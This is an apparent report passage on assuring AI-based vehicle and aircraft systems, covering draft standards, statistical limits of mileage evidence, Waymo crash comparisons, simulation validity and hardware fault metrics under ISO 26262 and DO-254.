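SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that uses a W-shaped process similar to EASA's. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026, although the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. They missed that date, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) still cited the standard as an unpublished draft on 2 October. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

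The first issue will leave out information security and human factors. A study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

The FAA takes part in the committee but, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished component. It wants developers to set requirements for measurable characteristics, such as expected error, confidence, sensitivity to input changes and data completeness, and then show that the installed system meets them.

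The FAA's argument is reasonable, because two companies could follow the same process and produce detectors with very different miss rates. But a certifier would need the process records as well as the measured miss rate, because the measurement is only as good as the test data, and a reviewer needs the records to judge that data.

AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, applies to autonomous systems in any industry. It has six stages, from defining the scope of the safety work to deploying the model. At each stage, the developer produces evidence and part of the argument connecting that evidence to the system's hazards. For the shuttle, the developer would need to demonstrate a miss rate of 1% and explain why that is low enough. AMLAS sets no performance thresholds, so its value depends on how well someone reviews the argument.

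ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, so it is the closest match for the shuttle. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, also lists ISO 22440, a draft on functional safety and AI systems in general.

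### Europe's proposed rules

EASA's concept paper is guidance, but the agency has begun to turn it into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to connect the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation.

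In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system can be and doesn't allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers can still train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled change. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It argues that people must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. A strict ban on black box systems would exclude most neural networks from these uses, however well they performed in tests.

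On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). The shuttle would belong in the last category if it flew. Comments closed on 12 August.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a 2026 blog post by mefby, describes two ideas in the new issue that would matter for certification. One is to use a precise description of the operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't trace an output to a requirement, but they can show that it occurred in conditions for which they had tested the system. This is reasonable only if the description is complete, which raises the problem of counting combinations again.

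The other idea is to lower the required assurance level by one step if an AI system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. Garmin made a similar argument for Autoland. The argument is weaker when the alternative is a competent pilot, because the developer must then show that the system prevents more accidents than it causes.

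### What the research programmes found

EASA supported its guidance with a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), on how well models generalise, whether data are complete and representative, and how robust models are (EASA, 2026). The 2024 concept paper reports that MLEAP found no universal test for data completeness. Developers have to combine several methods for each case, and most cases also need extensive work and judgement from experts.

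One of those methods compresses the data into two or three dimensions and plots them, so that an empty area may reveal a missing kind of image. For the shuttle, that might be wet roads at night. But the plot discards most of the detail in the images, so wheelchair users could be missing without leaving a visible gap, and a plot without gaps doesn't show that nothing is missing.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) reports on an FAA research project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. The project assessed verification methods, runtime assurance and contingency plans, and similarly concluded that, across the field, safety-critical uses need significant advances in both assurance and certification. The report recommends new standards specifically for AI and more research on monitoring systems while they operate.

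## Using mileage, simulation and track tests as evidence

Tests on 10,000 recorded crossings can show how often the shuttle's main channel misses people, but the town's target concerns collisions on its own streets. The most direct way to check whether the shuttles meet that target is to drive them there and count the collisions. This works well for frequent events but takes far too long for rare ones.

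### The rule of three

Suppose collisions happen independently at a constant average rate of r per km. The probability of driving n km without one is then e^(−rn). The developer wants to rule out any rate so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives:

r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

If no events occur in n units, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n per unit.

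To support a rate of one serious-injury collision per 10 million km, the shuttles would have to drive 30 million km without one. At 1.2 million km a year, this would take the fleet 25 years. If one collision happened, the requirement would rise to about 47 million km, or 40 years.

A safe fleet could easily fail this test. If its true rate of serious collisions were half the target, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30 million km without one. Even at a tenth of the target rate, the chance would be 74%.

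Demonstrating by flight testing that a system meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would require three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years, and 1,000 aircraft would need about 340.

### The limits that researchers described in 1993

Two papers published in 1993 explained what these numbers mean for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered an apparent way to reduce the testing needed, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote on the output. If the versions failed independently, engineers could test each one for a reasonable time and multiply their failure probabilities. But experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Measuring how often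 this happens would take as much testing as measuring the system's reliability directly. The shuttle's two channels face the same obstacle.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before testing, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a probability of t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50% chance of completing another 1,000 but only about one chance in a million of completing another billion. Anyone who claims a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour must therefore get nearly all their confidence from evidence other than testing, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence was strong enough.

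In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that their rate was as low. A hundred cars driving continuously at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would need to be based on roughly 96 deaths.

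### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo said that month that its cars were driving more than four million miles a week, so the total has probably passed 275 million since. Its cars have been involved in fatal crashes.

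Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. It counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved. Waymo publishes the reductions as percentages and as numbers of crashes avoided, which together give these approximate counts:

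| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The difference is too large to be luck, even with only three crashes. The 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction in serious crashes is between 85% and 99% if the benchmark is right. The advantage could disappear only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

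Waymo's record also shows that mileage can support a target like the town's. Its cars have driven about 437 million km, and even the upper limit of 8.8 serious crashes is only one per 50 million km. However, the 20 shuttles would need 364 years to drive that far, and Waymo's record is evidence only about Waymo's own cars.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistical comparison. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) counts two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles and says Waymo was not directly responsible for either. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then hit the motorcyclist, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep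 crashing into Waymos* (2026).

Waymo's category of serious crashes, which includes fatal ones, contains only about three crashes up to June 2026. Its data should therefore include two or three fatal crashes, although Waymo leaves a case out until it obtains the police report.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Rate per 100 million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 to 2.7 |
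| 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.2 |

American drivers average about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. Both intervals contain rates much lower than this and rates more than twice as high, so we can learn very little about deaths from the same mileage that gives a clear result for serious injuries. One more crash could also change the estimate considerably. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. Dallas isn't one of the five areas in the data.

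Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher whom Zipper interviewed, divided 127 million miles by two deaths and concluded that Waymo's death rate was worse than the national average. Besides having a wide interval, this comparison mixes two ways of calculating a rate. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. The national death rate uses the first method and Waymo's crash record uses the second, so the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it is.

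Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that autonomous vehicles will have to drive about two billion miles before their death rate can be clearly compared with that of human drivers. Human drivers would cause about 25 deaths over that distance at the national rate.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places, using federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. It found that the driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile, and in 81% fewer injury crashes (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

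The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count, because companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers examined 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. Of these, 64 happened during about 50 million miles of driverless Waymo travel. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

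With 64 crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76% because of chance alone. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count adds uncertainty, but Waymo would be no better than human drivers only if they had rejected two-thirds of the crashes that belonged in the count.

The results differed by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively few miles. Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but IIHS's 35% figure also includes crashes that only damaged property. Waymo (2025) warns that California's police records miss many of these, which makes human drivers look safer. The missing records can't fully explain San Francisco's smaller reduction, because they also affect Los Angeles. A certifier should therefore be cautious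 about applying an average from several cities to a new one.

IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

### Objections to the comparison

Several researchers think these comparisons unfairly favour Waymo. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle test centre, told Zipper that Waymo has driven mostly on city streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's benchmark also excludes freeways, which largely answers the objection for city streets, but the record isn't enough to support claims about freeways.

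The counting rules can also leave out crashes that Waymo helps to cause. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it wasn't qualified to drive. It stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, a driver steering round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nobody hit the Waymo, and Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which its own vehicle makes contact, because police data omit vehicles that don't.

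The benchmark's drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That suits a test of whether Waymo improves on current traffic, but UN Regulation 185 requires comparison with a competent and careful driver. Waymo uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in other research, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

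A crash is less likely to injure someone when the car is empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was injured in 66% of human crashes but only 28% of crashes involving several companies' driverless vehicles. When the driverless vehicle had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by as much as its injury crashes. This is good evidence that Waymo has fewer crashes, but the shuttle's developer couldn't apply Waymo's injury rate to a vehicle full of standing passengers.

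Waymo also raises the human injury benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The serious-injury benchmark isn't corrected this way, so if any serious-injury crashes by human drivers go unreported, Waymo's advantage would be larger than it appears.

The objection about software is harder to answer. Waymo combines results from every version, and Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total and that smaller groups of miles give less certain results. At its current scale, however, Waymo could check a single version separately for serious injuries. A version could drive 40 million miles in ten weeks, and the benchmark predicts between eight and nine serious crashes over that distance. If there were none, the rule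 of three would support a claim that the serious crash rate was at least 65% below the benchmark. The shuttle fleet is far too small for this check, so it matters more whether its old mileage remains valid after an update.

Most serious crashes involving automated vehicles begin with another road user's mistake, according to the available reports. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. But Waymo writes these reports, and their wording can mislead. Jang used a language model to classify driverless crashes from companies' descriptions. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Even so, the contact records show that in the more serious rear-end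 crashes, automated vehicles hit the vehicle in front only about one-eighth as often as another vehicle hit them.

Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The rule of three leaves out everything the shuttle's developer has learned from hazard analysis, detector tests and simulation. Bayesian inference can include this evidence. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible collision rate, and updates it as the shuttles drive. But engineers can rarely justify a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience can make the driving record seem like stronger evidence of safety than it is.

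In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers need to state only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced an early form for software in 2011, and Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied the approach to autonomous vehicles in 2020.

Suppose reviewers accept, before service begins, that there is a 90% probability that the shuttles have no more than one serious-injury collision per 100 million km. This is ten times better than the target. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly that rate, because any lower rate would fit a clean record better. It puts the other 10% just above the target rate, where a clean record takes longest to rule it out. If x is the clean distance in tens of millions of km, the probability that the shuttles meet their target is:

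0.9e^(−0.1x) / [0.9e^(−0.1x) + 0.1e^(−x)]

This reaches 95% when x is 0.83, so the fleet needs 8.3 million km, which takes about seven years instead of 25. The 95% here has a slightly different meaning from the 95% in the rule of three. It is a probability that the target is met, whereas the rule of three limits how often a clean record would mislead the developer.

The saving depends heavily on the reviewers' starting confidence. At 80%, the fleet would need 17 million km, or about 14 years. At 50%, it would need 33 million km, which is more than the rule of three requires. The developer must therefore defend this one number openly, using evidence that does not include the kilometres counted later.

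Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour still can't be verified by testing. Even after 10,000 failure-free flight hours, the odds that an aircraft system meets the target would improve by only about 0.001%, which agrees with Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion.

### Simulation and its credibility

Simulation lets developers create rare situations as often as they like. Developers usually begin with a type of scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. They then choose ranges for the pedestrian's speed, the shuttle's speed and the distance between them, and run many combinations of these values.

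Developers also have to check which situations their tests leave out. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, point out that most checks consider one factor at a time, or combinations of two or three. They instead represent each traffic scene as a network of road users, with links that record who is ahead, behind, alongside or coming the other way. Comparing networks from real traffic with those from the tests could reveal, for example, that no test includes a cyclist beside the shuttle while a bus approaches. The comparison would reveal a lack of tests in low sun only if engineers also recorded the light.

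Scenario tests don't directly give a collision rate, because dangerous scenarios are much more common in the tests than on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this. Suppose someone steps out dangerously close to a shuttle once every 100,000 km. The simulator can make this happen every 100 km and count each resulting collision as one-thousandth of a collision. Five collisions in a million simulated km would then represent a real rate of one per 200 million km. But if people actually step out twice as often, the real rate is twice as high, and running more simulations would not correct the error.

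The simulated vehicle must also behave like the real one. If the simulated shuttle stops from 30 km/h in 7 m on a wet road but the real one takes 9 m, some real collisions would appear in the simulation as near misses. Engineers can find this error by repeating a sample of simulated stops on a track. It is harder to check whether simulated spray affects a camera as real spray does, or whether simulated pedestrians react realistically when a shuttle hesitates.

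In November 2026 ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international standard for deciding whether a simulator is fit for testing automated vehicles. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the standard covers the simulator's performance, how developers built it and how they use it. How they use it matters because a simulator that predicts braking accurately may still be useless for testing cameras. The standard can support the evidence that UN Regulation 185 requires, but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. It is too early to know whether the standard will stop developers from relying on poor simulators.

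### The Mcity test of Autoware

Developers normally run their own simulations, so *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage test that an outside body can carry out without access to a vehicle's software. The first stage resembles a driving test and checks specific skills. The second puts the automated driving system into simulated traffic and uses importance sampling to estimate its crash rate.

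Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system. The first stage covered 14 skills, with 33 to 99 cases each. They graded the cases by how hard the vehicle would have to brake and ran each one three times. Autoware failed a skill if it had a single collision.

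Autoware passed six of the 14 tests. It avoided every pedestrian on a marked crossing but collided in 79% of the runs in which a pedestrian crossed elsewhere, the same situation as in the Tempe crash. It also failed the test of turning left across oncoming traffic, although it collided in fewer than 3% of those runs. Both count as failures, so the collision rates are more informative than the pass-or-fail results.

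In the second stage, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps through simulated streets. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01×10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00×10⁻⁶ per mile. The laps also exposed faults that the researchers hadn't designed a scenario to find. For example, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck when another car entered a small roundabout at one position. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

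The researchers checked their traffic model by measuring how often its simulated human drivers crashed. The rate was 2.93×10⁻⁶ per mile, very close to the real figure. But this match doesn't show that simulated drivers respond to an automated vehicle's unusual behaviour as real drivers would. The researchers also gave Autoware the true position of every object instead of making it use its sensors, so its crashes came from its decisions, and the test provides no evidence about its ability to detect people.

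With a gap this large, even a tenfold error in the simulation would leave Autoware far worse than human drivers, but a twofold error could change the conclusion for a system close to human performance.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving on a real track, using robotic platforms that carried a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten cases. The researchers presented this as a demonstration of the method. It would be weak evidence of safety, because even if the cases had been a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

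### Matching the test to the severity

The rarer an event is, the longer a fleet has to drive without one to support a claim about its rate. In the table below, the rates for damage and minor injuries are also invented targets for the shuttle. The rate for deaths is the European Commission's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, converted to a rate per distance using the shuttle's average speed.

| Event | Rate to support | Distance without an event | Time for the 20 shuttles |
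|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with damage only | 1 per 100,000 km | 300,000 km | 3 months |
| Minor injury | 1 per million km | 3 million km | 2.5 years |
| Serious injury | 1 per 10 million km | 30 million km | 25 years |
| Death | 1 per 200 million km | 600 million km | 500 years |

A trial of a few months, probably with safety drivers on board, can therefore support a claim about minor damage. A claim about minor injuries takes a few years. For serious injuries, the developer needs either a much larger fleet running the same system on similar streets or strong earlier evidence. The town could not collect enough mileage to support a claim about deaths.

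Predicting severe crashes from the more frequent minor ones can be misleading because the ratio between them can change. In Waymo's human benchmark, there are about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. Applying this ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would predict about ten serious crashes, but Waymo had three. The same method would predict too few serious crashes for a vehicle that rarely crashed but failed to brake when it did.

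Track tests can support claims about how the shuttle responds to a specific demand. The design assumes that the shuttle's runtime monitor fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The developer could support this with 3,000 successful emergency stops, which would take a month at 100 a day. The tests would need to include different obstacles and weather, and the claim would apply only to the conditions tested. The tests would not show how often such emergencies occur in the town.

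Simulation is most useful for finding failures and for comparing two versions of the software in identical situations, where errors in the traffic model may partly cancel out. It can support a claim about the rate of serious collisions only if the developer has separate evidence for how often each dangerous situation occurs and how well the sensors work in it. An estimate of the death rate would also depend on a model of how badly each collision would injure someone. A simulated death rate is therefore a prediction from several models, and the developer can check only parts of it before the shuttles enter service.

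## Assuring the computing hardware

All the tests so far assume that the shuttle's computer calculates correctly and finishes on time. Random faults, design errors and timing interference can each make this assumption false, and they need different remedies.

A random fault affects one chip at an unpredictable moment, for example when a connection wears out or radiation flips a stored bit. Engineers can estimate how often this happens and protect against it with a second, identical chip. A design error is in every copy of the chip from the start. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to get some divisions slightly wrong because a lookup table on the chip lacked five entries. Two Pentiums would have produced the same wrong answer, so comparing their results would not have revealed the error. *SafeDSE* (2026), which covers the choice of safety architectures, therefore relies on identical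 copies to protect against random faults and differently designed copies to protect against design errors. With timing interference, the answer is right but late because other software was using the same part of the chip.

### Design errors and DO-254

DO-254, the aviation standard for electronic hardware, dates from April 2000 and addresses design errors much as DO-178C does for software. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) explains how to apply it at levels A to C. A company that develops its own chip must check that the chip's requirements are correct and complete, and show that the chip is fast enough across the range of temperatures and supply voltages and despite small manufacturing variations. At levels A and B, it must also trace the detailed design back to the requirements.

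A chip counts as simple only if tests and analyses can together show that it works correctly in all foreseeable conditions. The braking rule of the shuttle's runtime monitor could probably run on a simple chip.

The pedestrian detector needs a powerful commercial chip, and EASA notes that the buyer of such a chip usually can't see its design data. Any chip with several processing elements or a graphics processor counts as complex, and EASA accepts that verifying all its configurations is impractical. The buyer has to study the manufacturer's list of known errors, work out how the functions in use could fail, and pass these failures to the safety analysis. At levels A and B, the buyer must also show that unused functions can't disturb the ones in use, and plan for accidental changes to critical settings.

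These precautions suit a chip that has been on sale for years, because other customers have already found many of its errors, but a new AI chip has no such history. Forsberg, Schwierz and Lundqvist argue that current avionics guidance is inadequate for the next generation of devices, including hardware for machine learning. They propose an assurance case based on the Overarching Properties that Paul, Prince and colleagues explored for learned avionics.

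DO-254 is being revised. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 243* (2024) calls the standard effective but says the technology is evolving quickly and some topics may need new guidance. EUROCAE's *Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* page gives 31 March 2028 as the target date for the European edition, by which time the current standard will be almost 28 years old.

### Timing interference between cores

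Most modern processors have several cores, each of which can run a separate program. The cores share memory and internal connections, so one program can delay another even if they exchange no data.

Suppose the shuttle's developer saves money by running the monitor on a spare core of the main computer. Each check of the road takes 40 milliseconds when the monitor runs alone, but 400 milliseconds when another core is recording video, because the two compete for memory. The shuttle travels 3.3 m in 400 milliseconds at top speed. The monitor brakes for obstacles within 10 m and the shuttle needs 7 m to stop, so the delay uses up the whole 3 m margin, even though every calculation is correct.

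EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) explains how aircraft developers should handle interference between processor cores. They must find every "interference channel", such as shared memory, reduce its effects and verify that the reduction works. They must then show that each program finishes on time even in the worst case. Unless they have dealt with the interference, they must test with all the software running on the actual chip, because a simulation of its proprietary internals is less likely to be accurate. FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) is the American counterpart.

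Robust partitioning reduces this work by guaranteeing each program its own memory and execution time whatever the other cores do, so developers can test the programs separately. At levels A and B, they must also provide a way to detect processor failures and contain their effects. One option is a "safety net" outside the chip, which for the shuttle would mean giving the monitor its own processor.

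The guidance exempts graphics processors that work under another core's control and connect to it only through a conventional data bus. An AI accelerator that shares memory with the main cores isn't exempt, and sharing memory is a common way to make these chips fast.

### Random faults and ISO 26262's three numbers

ISO 26262 sets numerical limits for random hardware faults. It measures failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation.

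| Grade | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Rate of dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | At least 90% | At least 60% | Under 100 FIT (recommended) |
| ASIL C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Under 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Under 10 FIT |

The single-point fault metric concerns faults that can cause the hazard alone, either because nothing protects against them or because the protection misses them. *ACCESS* (2024) gives the formula:

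metric = 1 − (rate of unprotected and missed faults) / (rate of all faults in safety-related hardware)

Suppose the shuttle's computer has a raw fault rate of 2,000 FIT, or 2×10⁻⁶ per hour. If nothing detected the faults and each one seriously injured someone, the computer would use up the town's entire target. The next table shows what happens when the computer detects most faults and stops the shuttle safely.

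| Faults detected | Rate left | Share of the shuttle's target | Meets ASIL D's 99%? | Under 10 FIT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 FIT | 10% | No | No |
| 99% | 20 FIT | 1% | Yes | No |
| 99.6% | 8 FIT | 0.4% | Yes | Yes |

At 99% detection, the computer's dangerous failure rate is 20 FIT, which is only 1% of the town's target but still fails ASIL D. ISO 26262 doesn't relax its limit for small fleets. At 20 FIT, 20 shuttles would have one dangerous failure in about 830 years, while a million cars with the same computer, each running 400 hours a year, would have eight a year.

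The percentage and the rate measure different things. A large chip can detect a very high percentage of its faults and still leave too many undetected, as in the second row. A small sensor chip with 50 FIT and 85% detection would leave only 7.5 FIT undetected but miss the percentage target.

Even 8 FIT may be too much, because the limit covers all the hardware that could cause the hazard. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* describes how developers divide this limit among components. If the computer accounts for 8 FIT, less than 2 FIT remains for the camera, wiring and brakes.

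### Faults that wait

The latent fault metric concerns faults that do nothing until a second fault occurs. Suppose the circuit that detects the computer's errors has a failure rate of 200 FIT, and nothing ever tests it. Each shuttle runs for 3,000 hours a year. Over a ten-year life, the circuit will on average have been running for 15,000 hours when the computer develops a fault, so the chance that it has already failed is:

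200×10⁻⁹ × 15,000 = 0.003

The circuit would miss 0.3% of the 1,992 FIT that it should detect, or about 6 FIT. Adding the 8 FIT it misses anyway gives 14 FIT, which is too high for ASIL D. Yet the design passes the latent fault metric, because only about 9% of the faults counted are latent. If the circuit tested itself every morning, the extra 6 FIT would almost disappear.

These results are less exact than they look. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016) warns that published component failure rates vary widely and that analysts tend to treat related events as independent. The calculation also excludes design errors.

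The detection figure also needs evidence. Developers usually get it by injecting faults into a model of the chip and counting how many the protection detects. By the rule of three, detecting all of 750 randomly chosen faults would support a detection rate of at least 99.6% with 95% confidence, while 300 would support 99%. Running this many tests is practical, but the result is useful only if the injected faults resemble those that real chips develop.

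### Detecting a fault in time

The established way to catch random faults is lockstep, in which two identical cores run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs. One core usually runs slightly behind the other. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) explains that, because of this delay, an electrical disturbance hits the cores at different points in the program, so any errors it causes are likely to differ.

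Lockstep is common in small processors, but *PEEK* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it needs more than twice the area and power of a single core, which is prohibitive for large processors. The paper's design instead has small cores recheck a large core's work in short segments. Earlier designs of this kind checked applications but not the operating system. In one set of tests, the operating system accounted for only about 5% of computing time, but leaving it out kept coverage below the 97% needed for ASIL C. In embedded programs, coverage was mostly below 90%. The new design checks both applications and the operating system, detects errors within microseconds and slows the large core by about 2%. It protects a general-purpose processor, so it isn't evidence that the same method would work for an AI accelerator.

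The vehicle also has to respond before the fault causes harm. According to Wang and colleagues, it typically has a few milliseconds. If the shuttle's main computer took 30 seconds to restart, the shuttle would travel 250 m at top speed in that time. A second computer must therefore already be running and able to stop the shuttle.

### Why large AI chips are hard to assure

In *Assurance Argument Elements for Off-the-Shelf, Complex Computational Hardware* (SAFECOMP 2020), Ashmore and Sharp of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory consider what evidence a developer would need to assure a large commercial AI chip. They conclude that the aviation guidance on multi-core processors isn't sufficient, because AI chips are much more complex and the guidance covers chance events but not attacks. They also consider it practically impossible to assure such a chip for every possible program,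 so the developer has to assure it for one particular use.

Some of the difficulty comes from chip designs that are not disclosed to the buyer. The buyer may know that a chip has a "safety island", a separate section that monitors the chip for faults, but not how well its designers isolated it from the rest. Ashmore and Sharp suggest causing failures elsewhere on the chip to see whether the island responds. They also suggest running "enemy processes", programs written to compete for shared resources, to find interference that normal software rarely causes. Both tests can reveal problems, but without the design data nobody can tell how many remain.

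Parallel calculation adds a form of interference that can change the result as well as the timing. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 1. If an AI chip divides a long sum between thousands of small units and adds the parts in whatever order they finish, the same image can produce slightly different scores. The developer can usually prevent this by fixing the order, which slows the calculation somewhat.

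The compiler, which translates a trained network into instructions for the chip, also affects the order of calculations. Developers can't inspect how a closed compiler does this. Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, argue that open designs would help, because several companies could share the work of qualifying a compiler. Their cost model is untested, but prototypes of open designs exist. Solé i Bonet, Wolf and Kosmidis (2025), in *A RISC-V Multicore and GPU SoC Platform with a Qualifiable Software Stack*, describe one for spacecraft that combines open-standard processors with an AI accelerator and a graphics processor. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) covers an AI accelerator whose compiler, though open, would still have to follow DO-178C and DO-254 before an aircraft could use it.

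### Differences between training and target hardware

A network's outputs can change when it moves from the training computer to the one that runs it in service (the target). Requiring identical outputs would be very expensive, so Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) calculate how much the outputs can change before the network fails one of its performance requirements (*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*).

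Researchers tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The network had to score at least 0.83 on one measure of fit. After training it scored 0.841, so each output could change by up to 0.008 and the network would still meet the requirement. They then ran 4,288 test cases in several number formats.

| Number format | Largest change in output | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on the embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
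| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
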